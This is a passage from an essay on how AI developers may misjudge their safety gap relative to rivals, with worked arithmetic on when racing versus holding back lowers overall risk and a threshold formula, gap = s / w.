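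The results in *OptimismBench* differed little whether the person in the situation was "you", a friend or a stranger, which is mildly reassuring. But the study didn't test how models compare their own developer with a rival, and newer models may behave differently. Someone who wants a model's opinion should give it both companies' evidence in the same format, with the names removed, and try models from more than one developer.

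### Correcting too far

All these methods can lead someone to shrink a real gap. Operators with a lot of control tend to underestimate it, and Harris and colleagues found no reliable optimism once they removed the statistical problems from their studies. A side that automatically treats its own confidence as bias may therefore make its judgement worse.

Suppose one side's true risk is 20%, its rival's is 30%, each has an even chance of winning a race, and racing adds three percentage points. If the safer side holds back, its rival wins and the risk is 30%. If it races, the risk is the 25% average plus 3 points, or 28%. A safer side that wrongly concludes the two are equally dangerous will hold back and raise the risk by two points. A verified joint halt would still be much better than either choice.

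The opposite mistake can be worse. If the same side exaggerates the gap to 30 points, it will be willing to race when racing adds 12 points. The true risk of racing is then 37%, seven points higher than the risk of holding back. Which mistake is worse depends on the numbers, so a general rule to be modest won't help.

A careless rival can also exploit a rule that treats every claim to be safer as self-flattery. Under that rule, a company gains nothing by actually being safer, and its competitors can dismiss good evidence as bias. How much of the perceived safety gap to keep should depend on the evidence about each side's safeguards.

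It is often easier to work out how large a gap the decision requires than to estimate the true gap exactly. Rearranging the earlier formula gives:

**smallest gap that justifies racing = s / w**

If racing adds three points of risk and a side has an even chance of winning, racing is justified on safety grounds only if the rival is at least six points more dangerous. A side with good evidence of a 10-point gap could then race if no joint halt was available, even without being sure of the exact figure. If it had only one chance in four of winning, it would need a 12-point gap, and the same evidence would no longer be enough.
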